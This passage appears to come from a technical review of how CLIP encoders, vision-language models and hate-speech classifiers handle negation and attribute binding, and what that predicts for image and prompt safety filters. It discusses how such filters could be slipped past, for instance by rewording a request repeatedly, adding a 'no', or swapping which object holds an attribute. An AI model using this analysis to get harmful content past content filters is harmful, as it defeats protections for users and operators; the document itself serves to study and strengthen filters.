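The right pairs total 0.56 and the wrong pairs 0.54, so the model passes the matching test. Suppose caption B describes a forbidden scene and a filter flags any picture whose similarity to B exceeds a threshold. Every threshold that catches picture 2 also blocks picture 1, which is harmless. The matching test cancels out the model's tendency to score picture 1 higher, but only because both pictures are available, and a filter normally has one picture at a time. A classifier trained on the embeddings might still extract which attribute belongs to which object, so this example applies only to filters that compare a picture with stored phrases.

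### Vision-language models and crowded scenes

GPT-4.1, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in April 2025, scored far higher than the encoder pairs in Zhu and colleagues' results. It scored 91.4 on Winoground, but the human score of 85.5 uses the stricter group score, on which GPT-4.1 scored 69.8. A vision-language design isn't enough by itself. SmolVLM-256M, a very small vision-language model, had a group score of 7.3, the same as CLIP. This matters for filters because operators have good reason to prefer small, cheap models.

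Scenes with more than two objects are harder. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments with such scenes. In one, a vision-language model described objects less accurately as more of them shared features. A red square, a red circle and a blue circle, for example, are harder to keep apart than three objects with nothing in common. In another, a model asked to describe one cell in a grid of shapes reported "a triangle with an X inside", which combined shapes from two neighbouring cells. Such errors became much rarer when the researchers cut the grid into separate pictures, so the model could evidently recognise the shapes and only had trouble keeping them apart.

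Other work has started to explain these errors inside the models. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that vision-language models bind features using a kind of internal index for each object's position, which doesn't depend on what the object is, and traced binding errors to failures of this mechanism. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) found that when Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, searched for a target among other objects, errors arose when the target's internal representation overlapped with those of its neighbours. A crowd of similarly dressed people, one of whom has a weapon, would presumably be a hard case of this sort.

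The strongest models of late 2026 are much better than GPT-4.1, but they still misread pictures. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested them on spatial puzzles like those websites use to tell people from bots. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts, and Gemini 4 Argon failed 153. Misreading the picture caused 57.1% of frontier models' failures. The leading cause was misjudged depth, which isn't a binding error.

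*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently models answer elementary questions. The exam has 544 prompts, grouped into families of one original question and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five recent models had failed it, so error rates should be lower on ordinary easy questions than on the exam.

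The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required the models to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the top score, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra.

The stricter figure matters more for a filter, because a user can keep changing a request until one version passes. If a filter caught 97% of harmful pictures and its errors were independent, at least one of 20 variants would get through about 46% of the time. Errors on close variants are probably not independent, so the real figure could be quite different.

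Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. Two of the published questions clearly involve binding. One is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, and the other is to count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. Several models from different companies failed both. But visual perception also covers plain counting and reading, so binding errors must account for less than 73%.

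## Do encoders understand negation?

CLIP and similar pairs of image and text encoders handle negation badly, often scoring a picture of a dog about as highly for "no dog" as for "a dog". The text encoder's output does reflect the "no", but this has little effect on the match score between caption and picture. Extra training has raised scores on negation tests, though some of the gains come from shortcuts or from better recognition of everything else in the picture.

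### Retrieval and multiple choice

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) introduced NegBench, a test with about 79,000 examples from photographs, videos and chest X-rays. Its retrieval task uses ordinary captions with an added statement that some plausible object is absent, such as a fork in a photograph of people making pies. The model must find the photograph that matches the caption in a large collection. CLIP ranked the right photograph in its top five results for 54.8% of the original COCO captions and 48.0% of the negated ones. The drop is modest, presumably because the rest of the caption still identifies the photograph.

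The multiple-choice task is harder. Each question has one picture and four captions that differ in what they affirm or deny, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. CLIP's best accuracy was 39%, on COCO photographs. SigLIP and AIMV2, two newer encoder pairs, did no better, and neither did versions of CLIP with up to seven times as many parameters.

A model that ignores the word "no" can score below chance on this task. One NegBench picture shows a person and no fork, and the four captions amount to:

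- a person but no fork (correct)
- a fork but no person
- a fork
- no person

Without the "no", the first two captions both become "person, fork", the third becomes "fork" and the fourth becomes "person". The fourth fits the picture best, so the model picks "no person", which is false. CLIP's errors follow this pattern. On VOC2007, another set of labelled photographs, it got 82% of the questions right when the correct caption contained only affirmations, and 3% when it contained only negations.

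The overall score seems to depend a lot on the version of the test. Alhamoud and colleagues report 16% for CLIP on COCO in an appendix, while *Know-Thy-Not* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports 24%. NegBench has one version with fixed sentence templates and another that a language model paraphrased, which may explain some of the difference. The scores are all poor, but small differences between papers mean little.

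Alhamoud and colleagues also tested two medical encoder pairs on chest X-rays. The models first chose between two conditions as a control, then between "shows Lung Opacity" and "does not show Lung Opacity". Accuracy fell by 15.8% for BioMedCLIP and 33.2% for CONCH when the choice involved negation.

LLaVA did much better than the CLIP models on NegBench's photographs, even though it uses CLIP's image encoder. It processes the captions with a language model instead of CLIP's text encoder, so CLIP's trouble with negation probably comes mainly from its text encoder or from the way it compares image and text embeddings.

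### Why training teaches so little about "no"

People who caption pictures mostly describe what is there. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Know "No" Better*, counted the captions containing "no", "not" or "without" in LAION-400M, a public collection that researchers have used to train open versions of CLIP. They found 2.9 million among 414 million captions, or 0.70%. The share was 0.75% and 0.93% in two larger collections. OpenAI trained the original CLIP on its own collection, where the share could differ.

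Many of these captions also don't describe anything missing from the picture. One, for a photograph of ribs, is a promise that the cook will "NOT fail", and another is about changing a car battery "WITHOUT losing settings". As with swapped attributes, a training batch will rarely contain both a caption and its negation.

If the data explanation is right, training on accurate captions that contain negation should help. Alhamoud and colleagues used a language model and an object detector to produce about 70 million such captions, some in multiple-choice format, and compared training on them with extra training on ordinary captions.

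| Extra training for CLIP | Retrieval, original captions | Retrieval, negated captions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| Ordinary captions | 58.8 | 54.5 | 34.7 |
| Negated captions | 58.5 | 57.8 | 47.3 |
| Negated captions and multiple choice | 54.2 | 51.9 | 54.4 |

Training on negated captions raised retrieval on negated queries by 9.8 points, but ordinary captions alone raised it by 6.5. Better evidence that negated captions help is that the gap between original and negated captions shrank to 0.7 points, and that multiple-choice accuracy rose only with negated training data. That accuracy was still only 54.4%, which is low for a model trained on millions of questions in the same format, so scarce data seems to be only part of the problem.

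### Where CLIP's text encoder processes negation

Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024) examined the internal workings of CLIP's text encoder in *How and where does CLIP process negation?* The encoder has 12 layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers for every word position. The final embedding comes from the last position.

They used pictures with two captions, such as "There are some giraffes" and "There are no giraffes". CLIP preferred the correct caption 69% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. To find where the encoder handles the "no", they ran the caption with "some" but replaced the numbers at one position in one layer with those from the caption with "no". They then calculated

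effect = (change in score from the replacement) / (change in score from using the whole negated caption)

For example, if the negated caption lowers the match with the picture from 25 to 21, and the replacement alone lowers it to 22, the effect is 3/4 (a drop of 3 points out of 4).

Up to layer 3, almost all of the effect was at the position of the word "no". At layer 4 it shifted to the last two positions, and from layer 8 onwards it was concentrated in the last position. So information about the negation reaches the place where the embedding is formed. But these results come from about 150 examples that CLIP clearly got right, so they describe how the process works when it succeeds.

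A few of CLIP's attention heads, the components that move information between positions, responded strongly to "no", but they did so equally in cases that CLIP got right and wrong, so they don't explain the failures. When Quantmeyer and colleagues kept only pictures where the object filled at least a tenth of the image, accuracy rose to 85%, so some of the errors may come from CLIP missing smaller objects rather than from negation.

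### Fine-tuning on negated captions

ConCLIP, from *Learn "No" to Say "Yes" Better* (2024), is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on the CC-Neg dataset. Each example has a picture, its true caption and a copy of that caption altered to deny something in the picture. ConCLIP chooses the true caption almost every time. But Park and colleagues point out that the negated caption is always false, so a model can succeed by rejecting every caption with a "no". Alhamoud and colleagues found that ConCLIP gives negated captions nearly the same embedding whatever object they mention, which is consistent with that shortcut.

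Park and colleagues built NegRefCOCOg, a test where the shortcut doesn't work. Each of its 440 cases has a negated phrase and two parts of one photograph that show the same kind of thing, such as two people. The phrase is true of only one part, so guessing is right 50% of the time.

They also fine-tuned their own model, NegationCLIP, on 229,000 picture-caption pairs. For most pairs, a language model proposed an object likely to be in the scene, a vision-language model confirmed that it was absent, and the language model noted its absence in the caption. The rest came from picture questions that people had answered "no", which added negated actions and attributes. Training changed only the text encoder.

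*Omni-NegCLIP* (Xu, 2026) combined the two kinds of training. The model learns to pull a picture towards true negated captions and push it away from false ones. Xu trained only the first six layers of the text encoder, after finding that the early layers learned negation better than the later ones. This fits where Quantmeyer and colleagues located the processing of "no".

| Accuracy (chance 50%) | CC-Neg | NegRefCOCOg |
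|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.7 | 57.7 |
| ConCLIP | 99.7 | 55.2 |
| NegationCLIP | 66.2 | 63.9 |
| Omni-NegCLIP | 99.6 | 64.5 |

The CC-Neg column is weak evidence about negation because of the shortcut, and Omni-NegCLIP was also trained on CC-Neg. On NegRefCOCOg, Omni-NegCLIP leads NegationCLIP by three cases out of 440. NegationCLIP's gain over CLIP is more convincing, but part of it comes from ordinary fine-tuning. When Park and colleagues trained CLIP on the same pictures with their original captions, without any negated ones, its score rose from 57.7% to 60.5%.

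The repair also somewhat improved image generation. Park and colleagues put NegationCLIP's text encoder into Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested it on 107 prompts with negation, such as one for a man not wearing a hat. The share of images that showed the subject without the unwanted thing rose from 30% to 45%.

*HANCLIP* (2026), a later fix based on hyperbolic geometry, raised the average multiple-choice score on NegBench for three CLIP variants, but only to 36–41%.

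### Repairs that leave CLIP unchanged

Fine-tuning can damage what an encoder already does well, so Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just What's There*, left CLIP frozen and added two small modules, together called CLIPGlasses. One estimates an embedding for the negated thing, and the other sets a weight λ for how strongly to penalise it:

score = s(picture, caption) − λ · s(picture, negated thing)

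For the caption "a cat without a dog", a picture of a cat alone might score 0.28 with the caption and 0.15 with "dog", while a picture of both animals might score 0.30 and 0.26. CLIP by itself would choose the picture of both. With λ set to 0.5, the penalty subtracts half of each picture's "dog" score, which leaves 0.205 for the cat alone and 0.17 for both animals, so the correct picture ranks first. A small classifier switches the penalty off when the caption has no negation.

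CLIPGlasses scored 96.6% on CC-Neg and 34.5% on NegBench's multiple-choice questions from COCO, where ConCLIP scored 25.7%. The comparable score for CLIP is probably 16%, from the appendix whose figure for another model, NegCLIP, matches the 10.2% that Xiao and colleagues report. CLIP's higher score of 39% probably comes from a different version of the test. If so, CLIPGlasses roughly doubled CLIP's score. Its accuracy on ordinary image classification was almost unchanged (53.3% on the standard ImageNet test, against 53.9% for CLIP).

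Kim and colleagues also subtract a penalty, but they use a grammar parser to find the negated noun and then check the picture for it. Their method scored 79.5% on the COCO questions and 92.1% on VOC2007, compared with the 24.4% and 27.2% they report for CLIP alone. Because the parser handles the "no", CLIP only has to recognise the objects. The result is therefore good evidence that CLIP can recognise objects, but not that its embeddings represent negation.

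Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi (2025) argue in *SpaceVLM* that no single point in the shared space can represent "not a cat", so they likewise split the caption into an affirmed and a negated part before encoding it. Without this method, SigLIP 2 found the right COCO photograph in its top five for 68.7% of ordinary captions but only 57.2% of negated ones. Splitting the captions raised the figure for negated ones to 68.9%.

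### What retrieval scores measure

Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues argue in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) that retrieval scores are a poor measure of whether a model understands negation. The benchmark counts only one photograph as correct for each caption, but a caption about a kitchen with nobody in it may fit several.

They therefore had a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, check whether the top photograph showed the right scene and, if so, whether the negated object was absent. CLIP's top result was correct 24% of the time by the benchmark's labels, but 40% of the time by Qwen3-VL's judgments. The last column below is the second figure divided by the first.

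| Top result, judged by Qwen3-VL-32B | Right scene | Right scene and negation respected | Share of right scenes that respect the negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 47.2% | 40.3% | 85% |
| ConCLIP | 47.2% | 41.6% | 88% |
| NegCLIP | 62.0% | 53.1% | 86% |
| CLIP trained on NegBench's negated captions | 49.9% | 43.8% | 88% |

NegCLIP scores clearly highest on both measures because it finds the right scene more often. Once they have found the scene, all the models handle the negation correctly about equally often. Sammani and colleagues credit the variety of NegCLIP's training examples, but its advantage may come from fine-tuning on COCO photographs, which this test also uses.

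Even plain CLIP gets 85% in the last column, which is hard to reconcile with its multiple-choice results unless the test is easy. It is probably easy because, as Kim and colleagues point out, the negated object is rarely in the competing photographs, so a model that ignores the negation seldom loses points. They built COCO-Confusion, where every collection includes photographs with both the wanted and the unwanted object. When they used SigLIP 2 to search for a car but no traffic light, all of the top five pictures had traffic lights. On a measure of how well a model ranks correct pictures above the others, with a maximum of 100, CLIP scored 63.2, NegationCLIP 72.9 and their own method 82.8. Fine-tuning on negated captions seems to teach a model something about negation, though much less than the headline scores suggest.

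### A direction for negation in CLIP

Sammani and colleagues also tested whether CLIP already has the information it needs to handle negation. They had a language model negate 4,000 captions, then trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) to distinguish the originals from the negated versions using the text encoder's activations. At layer 4, the probe was at least 99% accurate.

The probe's success is limited evidence that the encoder understands negation. The probe only has to detect that a caption contains a negation, and a bag of concepts with an entry for "no" would be enough for that. Its success doesn't show that the encoder records which object the "no" applies to.

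The more interesting result is that the probe can change CLIP's behaviour. Its weights define a direction, w, in the space of internal numbers. When a query contains a negation, Sammani and colleagues shift the numbers h at the last position in each layer towards it:

new h = (1 − α) · h + α · ‖h‖ · w

Here w has length 1, and α = 0.13 worked best. On 900 short queries, the share of top results that the largest judge accepted rose from 44.9% to 54.3%, without retraining CLIP. The model trained on NegBench's captions reached 53.1% with that judge but scored slightly higher than this method with two smaller judges, so the two methods are about equal on this measure.

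The shift is the same for "no fridge" and "no cashier", so it can't by itself specify what to exclude. The rest of the encoder must supply that, which suggests that CLIP has some usable information about what is being negated. In a further test with unusual scenes, the shift also raised the number of correct answers from six to eight, but the test had only ten queries.

### What this predicts for safety filters

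None of these experiments tested a safety filter, so what follows is a prediction. A prompt filter that compares CLIP text embeddings with stored concepts would probably treat "no gun" much like "gun" and "no clothes" much like "clothes". It would then block some harmless requests and pass some harmful ones. On pairs of prompts that differ only in a "no", its recall would probably be close to its false positive rate.

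How much CLIP's trouble with negation affects an image filter should depend on the phrases the filter stores. Stable Diffusion's original filter uses words like "nude" rather than "no clothes", so the problem should hardly matter there. It should matter if an operator stores a phrase like "a person without clothes", which might match pictures of dressed people quite well. Similarly, a phrase with an exception, such as "a knife, but not in a kitchen", could match knives in kitchens best.

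The prediction is weaker for a filter with a classifier trained on the embeddings, because the classifier might learn to use any information about negation that the embeddings contain. The prediction may not apply to prompt filters built on other text encoders. Alhamoud and colleagues found that a text-only encoder, Sentence Transformer, clearly separated affirmed from negated captions while keeping different objects apart.

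## Is the structure missing from the embeddings, or lost when they are compared?

CLIP's embeddings contain a good deal of information about which colour belongs to which object, but comparing a picture with a caption by cosine similarity loses nearly all of it. This matters because some filters make that comparison, while others use a classifier trained on the image embedding alone.

Two papers from 2025 seem to contradict each other. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that no shared space scored by cosine similarity can represent basic content and also binding, spatial relations or negation. *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) reports that very simple classifiers can extract binding from CLIP's embeddings. The second paper's measurements hold up better than the first paper's proof, but they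 also have limits that matter for filters.

### The impossibility argument

Kang and colleagues ask whether any placement of pictures and texts, however someone arrived at it, could meet a list of conditions. Every embedding has length 1, so cosine similarity is just the sum of the entry-by-entry products. For basic content and binding, the conditions amount to this:

- A picture of a car and a dog is closer to the text "car" than to the name of any absent object.
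- Pictures of a red car and a blue car are closer to each other than to a picture of a dog.
- A picture of a red car is closer to the text "red" than a picture of a blue car is.
- A picture of a red car and a blue dog does not have exactly the same embedding as a picture of a blue car and a red dog.

The proof begins with the position of a picture that shows two objects. Write i( ) for an image embedding and t( ) for a text embedding. Kang and colleagues look for the position that is as close as possible to the two objects and as far as possible from all the others:

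maximise i(car, dog) · [ i(car) + i(dog) − Σ i(other objects) ]

They assume that the embeddings of all the objects add up to roughly zero, because random directions in a space with many dimensions tend to cancel. The other objects then add up to −(i(car) + i(dog)), the bracket becomes 2(i(car) + i(dog)), and the best position is the sum of the two single-object embeddings, scaled back to length 1:

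i(car, dog) = ( i(car) + i(dog) ) / ‖ i(car) + i(dog) ‖

Attributes come next. A picture of a red car has to stay close to cars in general and also lean towards "red", so Kang and colleagues write it as

i(red car) = (1 − δ) · i(car) + p · t(red)

where δ is small and p keeps the length at 1. If "red" is equally close to cars and dogs, p is the same for both, so redness shifts every object in the same way.

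Suppose car, dog, red and blue each have their own direction, with p = 0.6 and δ = 0.2 (a large δ, to make the numbers easy to follow).

| | Car | Dog | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Blue dog | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Sum** | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Blue car | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Red dog | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| **Sum** | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The two scenes get identical embeddings, which violates the last condition. The space has become a bag of concepts.

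### Which assumptions carry the weight

The proof's weak step is its first, which replaces an inequality with a single best position. The conditions only require a picture of a car and a dog to be closer to "car" than to absent objects, and many positions satisfy that.

Adding a fifth number to each scene, 0.2 for the first and −0.2 for the swapped one, is enough to distinguish them. After scaling to length 1, both scenes have a similarity of 0.56 to "car" and to "dog", and 0 to an absent object with its own direction. Their similarity to each other is 0.96. All four conditions now hold, so they are compatible, at least in this small example.

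The other strong assumption is that "red" shifts every object's embedding in the same way, with nothing specific to red cars. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that it is strong, and they check it by adding random noise to the embeddings. The swapped scenes still had a similarity of about 1. But the condition rules out only a similarity of exactly 1, and random noise is a poor substitute for a consistent "red car" component that an encoder could learn.

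Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, reaches a similar, more general conclusion. Lo restates the conditions more strictly, requiring the right caption to score higher than every wrong one by some margin. They can still all hold for scenes with up to half as many objects as the embedding has dimensions, such as 256 objects for 512 dimensions. Collapse does follow if the text encoder ignores how words pair up, and the proof takes only three lines. The result of Kang and colleagues is therefore probably best read as a theorem about bags of concepts, a restriction introduced by its assumptions.

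Their intuition is partly right, though. Lo also constructs a code that binds, much like the child\*wine scheme, which ties concepts together before adding them. Each object and attribute is a random list of +1s and −1s, and multiplying two lists entry by entry binds them. For a scene with k objects, the right caption scores higher than the swapped one by about 2/k. But the product for "red car" resembles neither "red" nor "car", so the code no longer indicates that a car is present. Adding the car's own list back in fixes this but reduces the margin to about 1/k. Within this family of codes, basic content and binding do compete, but a designer can have some of both.

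The arguments about spatial relations and negation rely on the same kind of optimisation. For negation, it places "not chair" exactly opposite "chair". "Not chair" and "not penguin" are then only as similar as "chair" and "penguin", although a great many pictures contain neither. A component shared by all negated texts avoids the problem. If n is a direction unrelated to any object, one could set

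t(not chair) = 0.8 · n − 0.6 · t(chair)

Two negated texts would then have a similarity of about 0.64, while "not chair" and "chair" would have a similarity of −0.6. These values meet the conditions that Kang and colleagues set for negation.

### What linear probes find in CLIP

Koishigarina and colleagues used three collections of computer-generated scenes. CLEVR has coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders, and PUG:SPAR has pairs of animals. In PUG:SPAR, the left animal is always blue or covered in grass and the right one is red or made of stone, so a classifier could predict an animal's attribute from its position. They therefore made the third collection, PUG:SPARE, a version of PUG:SPAR where any of eight colours can appear on either side.

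They first had CLIP choose between the true caption and one with the attributes swapped. Then they trained one linear probe per object on the frozen embeddings. The cube's probe, for example, had to name the cube's colour in a scene that also contained another object.

| Accuracy | CLEVR | PUG:SPAR | PUG:SPARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption choice by cosine similarity (chance 0.50) | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
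| Probe on the image embedding | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Probe on the text embedding | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Guessing the attribute blindly | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Guessing between the two attributes present | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last row is the fairer baseline. A perfect bag of concepts would encode both colours but not which one the cube has, so a probe could be right half the time by guessing. In CLEVR the two colours are the same in one scene out of eight, which raises the figure to 0.56. The probes still score far above that.

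Koishigarina and colleagues divided the scenes so that a probe could not succeed by memorising combinations of objects. CLEVR has 192 combinations of two coloured objects, and they kept 19 of these for the final test. For example, a brown cube with a red cylinder might appear only in the test. But brown cubes appeared in training beside other objects, so a probe could still learn what a brown cube looks like in an embedding. The results therefore show that CLIP keeps familiar colour-shape pairs apart in new scenes, but not that it can bind any colour to any shape.

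The researchers also trained encoders from scratch to report which colours were present, a task that doesn't require linking colours to objects. Probes on these supposed bags of concepts scored 0.66 for images and 0.85 for text. Both scores are below CLIP's but above 0.56, so the encoders must have retained some binding anyway. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, found something similar in untrained encoders with random weights. On a stricter test, probes had to rank the objects in the scene above every other possible object, and they succeeded for 71% of images and 60% of texts. A large network apparently preserves much of its input even without training. That weakens the claim that CLIP has learned to bind, but it matters less for a filter, which only needs the information to be present.

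When Koishigarina and colleagues raised the number of objects in a scene from two to ten, the text probes' accuracy stayed above 0.8, while the image probes' accuracy fell gradually to around 0.6. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, since a scene with three cubes counted as correct only if the probe got all three colours right.

Another test was a search task in which each picture was full of green spheres and red cubes, and half of the pictures also contained one red sphere. The red sphere adds no new colour or shape, so only the combination of red and sphere distinguishes the pictures that contain it. A linear classifier on the image embedding detected the red sphere more than 80% of the time in scenes of up to 35 objects. Comparing the pictures with captions did no better than guessing.

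### Do the two results conflict?

Probes beat the last row of the table, which would be impossible if swapped scenes had identical embeddings, as the proof requires. CLIP's embeddings of these scenes must therefore differ, so CLIP lies outside the idealised space of Kang and colleagues. Their theorem may still hold, because it is about an ideal encoder pair and CLIP is plainly not ideal. But the probe results conflict with their practical conclusion that retraining or re-projecting the embeddings can't help.

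The embeddings of swapped captions differ only slightly. Lo measured the distance between them for 675 sets of two objects and two colours, and the average for a common version of CLIP corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.97. A probe can put its weight on the few directions where the two embeddings differ, whereas cosine similarity compares the whole embeddings, which are mostly the same.

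Uselis and colleagues explain how both findings can be true. They found that the embedding of a two-object scene is close to the sum of one vector for each object, much as in the proof. These sums account for up to 84% of the variation in image embeddings and 92% in text embeddings. Sums of separate colours and shapes account for up to 71% and 84% respectively, so a bag of concepts describes most of the embedding. But the vector for a red cube also has a part that belongs to neither "red" nor "cube", which the proof leaves out.

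The probes seem to use the part of the embedding that remains after the vectors for individual concepts are subtracted. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the colour and shape vectors from CLIP's image embeddings, a probe's accuracy on individual concepts fell from 94% to 5%, but its accuracy on whole objects fell only from 96% to 85%.

The comparison between picture and caption fails apparently because the image encoder and the text encoder record binding in different ways. Koishigarina and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only 0.09 to 0.20 between the weights of the image probes and those of the text probes. Uselis and colleagues add that neither encoder follows a simple rule. They trained small networks to predict a scene's CLIP embedding from a list of its colours and shapes, then tested them on objects absent from the training data. The predicted image embeddings usually contained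 the right concepts but had the right objects at most 20% of the time. If CLIP's vector for each combination is more or less arbitrary, there is little reason to expect its two encoders to match on a new one.

Training on web data also does little to make them agree on familiar ones. For the simple case with one wrong caption per picture, Lo proves a limit on how much the usual training rewards binding. If one wrong caption in a thousand were a swap, perfect binding would lower the loss by only about 0.0007 compared with a bag of concepts.

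Training on better data can fix this, at least in a toy setting. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of encoders from scratch on scenes of one or two objects, mostly given as symbols rather than pictures. They included swapped objects among the wrong answers and scored matches by ordinary cosine similarity. With 400 possible objects, the models needed to see about half of them before they reliably recognised the rest, and with 2,500 or more they needed about 30%. The trained models recognised both individual concepts and whole objects, a combination that Kang and colleagues call impossible.

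### A linear layer and dense similarity maps

The repair that Koishigarina and colleagues propose follows directly from their diagnosis. If both embeddings contain the binding in different forms, a translation between them should help. They leave CLIP frozen and multiply each text embedding by a square table of learned weights, A, before the comparison:

score = i(picture) · A t(caption)

For the larger CLIP model, A has about 590,000 weights, while CLIP itself has 428 million. After training with swapped captions as wrong answers, test-scene accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.95 on CLEVR, from 0.53 to 0.97 on PUG:SPAR and from 0.50 to 0.94 on PUG:SPARE.

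The gains on photographs are smaller. On the swapped captions in SugarCrepe, a layer trained on COCO raised accuracy from 0.62 to 0.74, almost level with NegCLIP's 0.75. A layer trained without any swapped captions reached 0.69, so more than half of the gain came from ordinary extra training. The layer also lowered CLIP's accuracy at naming single objects on ImageNet from 56% to 46%.

The layer scored only 1.29% on an older, harder version of the CLEVR task, which withholds some colour-shape pairs from training. A fully fine-tuned CLIP had scored 0.25%. Both scores are far below guessing, presumably because the models favoured the pairs they had already seen.

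Kang and colleagues use many embeddings per picture instead of one. CLIP also computes an embedding for each word or word fragment in the caption and for each small patch of the picture, but normally discards them at the end. The researchers keep them all and calculate the cosine similarity of every word with every patch. This produces a grid of 30 rows and 197 columns, a "dense cosine similarity map", which a small neural network learns to turn into one score. CLIP's embeddings for words like "left of" and "no" are of little use here, so the researchers replace those rows with a fixed random pattern for each word, which the network can learn to recognise.

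| Accuracy | Chance | CLIP | Dense maps, trained on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, colours and shapes | 25.0 | 20.2 | 39.9 |
| ARO, attributes | 50.0 | 61.8 | 68.1 |
| What'sUp, positions | 25.0 | 30.5 | 63.7 |
| NegBench, COCO photographs | 25.0 | 41.5 | 48.6 |

The improvement is large for positions, where the layout of the patches helps directly, and modest for negation. Without the fixed rows, a version trained on synthetic scenes fell from 62.6% to 48.6% on What'sUp. Natural sentences remain difficult. On SugarCrepe's swapped objects, the method scored 63.8% against CLIP's 60.2%, even after a language model simplified the captions. Accuracy at naming flowers dropped from 67.7% to 43.7%.

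Because the maps use patches, their success doesn't show that the single embedding lacks the information. Kang and colleagues tested that separately by training a small network on pairs of ordinary CLIP embeddings, and it scored 25.4% on What'sUp, which is chance level. But Koishigarina and colleagues trained their linear layer on half of the What'sUp data and scored 54% on the other half, up from 31%. The most likely explanation for the different results is the training data. Kang and colleagues used synthetic scenes, and what their network learned may not have carried over to photographs. The linear layer had an easier task because it was trained and tested on the same kind of photographs.

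### Predictions for three kinds of filter

These predictions are inferences from encoder results, mostly about colours.

A filter that compares a picture with stored texts, as Stable Diffusion's original filter does, should lose binding almost completely. If an operator stored the phrase "a child drinking wine and an adult drinking juice", the scene with the glasses swapped would probably score about the same. Encoding the objects separately and averaging their embeddings would probably work even less well. In *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026), text embeddings for single objects worked very well on their own, but averaging several into one query cut the share of correct pictures in the top ten results from 23.0% to 9.4%.

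A classifier trained on image embeddings need not have this problem, because it works like a probe. MultiHeaded is such a classifier, and Q16 arguably is too, since choosing the closer of two trained embeddings is equivalent to using a linear classifier. Such a filter could learn to use whatever binding the embedding contains, but only if its training examples required it. MultiHeaded's training labels cover only broad topics, and if nearly every training picture of a child with alcohol was harmful, detecting the two concepts would have been enough. Even a filter trained on matched pairs might fail on combinations missing from its training data, and would probably do worse in crowded scenes. A prompt filter trained on CLIP's text embeddings would probably work better, since the text probes were nearly perfect with two objects and stayed accurate with ten.

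A vision-language model usually receives the patch embeddings, so it may recover more than either of the other designs. The dense maps are some evidence for this, since they use patches that CLIP already computes and do much better on positions. However, Koishigarina and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which LLaVA 1.5, which receives patch embeddings, did poorly when searching for an odd object among distractors. In their own version of the task, a linear classifier succeeded with a single embedding from the CLIP image encoder that LLaVA uses. A guard model built like LLaVA could therefore miss a binding that its image encoder had preserved.

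## Do prompt filters read structure or react to words?

Early text classifiers mostly reacted to words. The best recent ones are much better at passing harmless sentences that contain alarming words. Few tests change only who does what to whom, so it is much less clear whether these classifiers keep track of it.

A filter that reacts to words blocks harmless sentences that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process on a computer, and passes harmful sentences that don't. Most published tests measure how often a filter blocks harmless sentences. Composed harm involves the other error, so a good score on those tests is only indirect evidence of how well a filter catches it.

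### Negation in HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests hate speech classifiers with 3,728 short cases, partly based on interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. The cases form 29 groups, 18 hateful and 11 harmless, and each harmless case is a minimal edit of a hateful one. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the same design to ten languages.

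Two of the groups test negation. One has statements that are hateful because of the negation, such as that some group's lives do not matter, and the other has statements that the negation makes non-hateful, such as "No Muslim deserves to die". Röttger and colleagues tested two commercial classifiers, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja, and two versions of BERT, an early language model, which they had trained on different collections of tweets.

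| Share flagged as hateful | BERT, first dataset | BERT, second dataset | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation creates the hate | 85% | 61% | 96% | 3% |
| Negation cancels the hate | 87% | 88% | 96% | 4% |
| Hate with swearing | 83% | 73% | 100% | 1% |
| Harmless swearing | 1% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

Perspective flagged 96% of both the hateful and the harmless sentences with negation. SiftNinja flagged almost nothing in either group, and the second BERT model flagged the harmless sentences more often than the hateful ones. A filter that treats a sentence as a bag of concepts would also flag both sides of matched pairs at equal rates, although these two groups are not exact counterparts.

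In one respect the classifiers did worse than a bag of concepts should, since the word "No" is enough to distinguish "No Muslim deserves to die" from its hateful counterpart. The cause may be the training data, in which only 5% to 6% of the tweets were hateful and probably few of those had a negated counterpart. Röttger and colleagues expected training on more negated hate to help, but could not rule out a limit in the models themselves.

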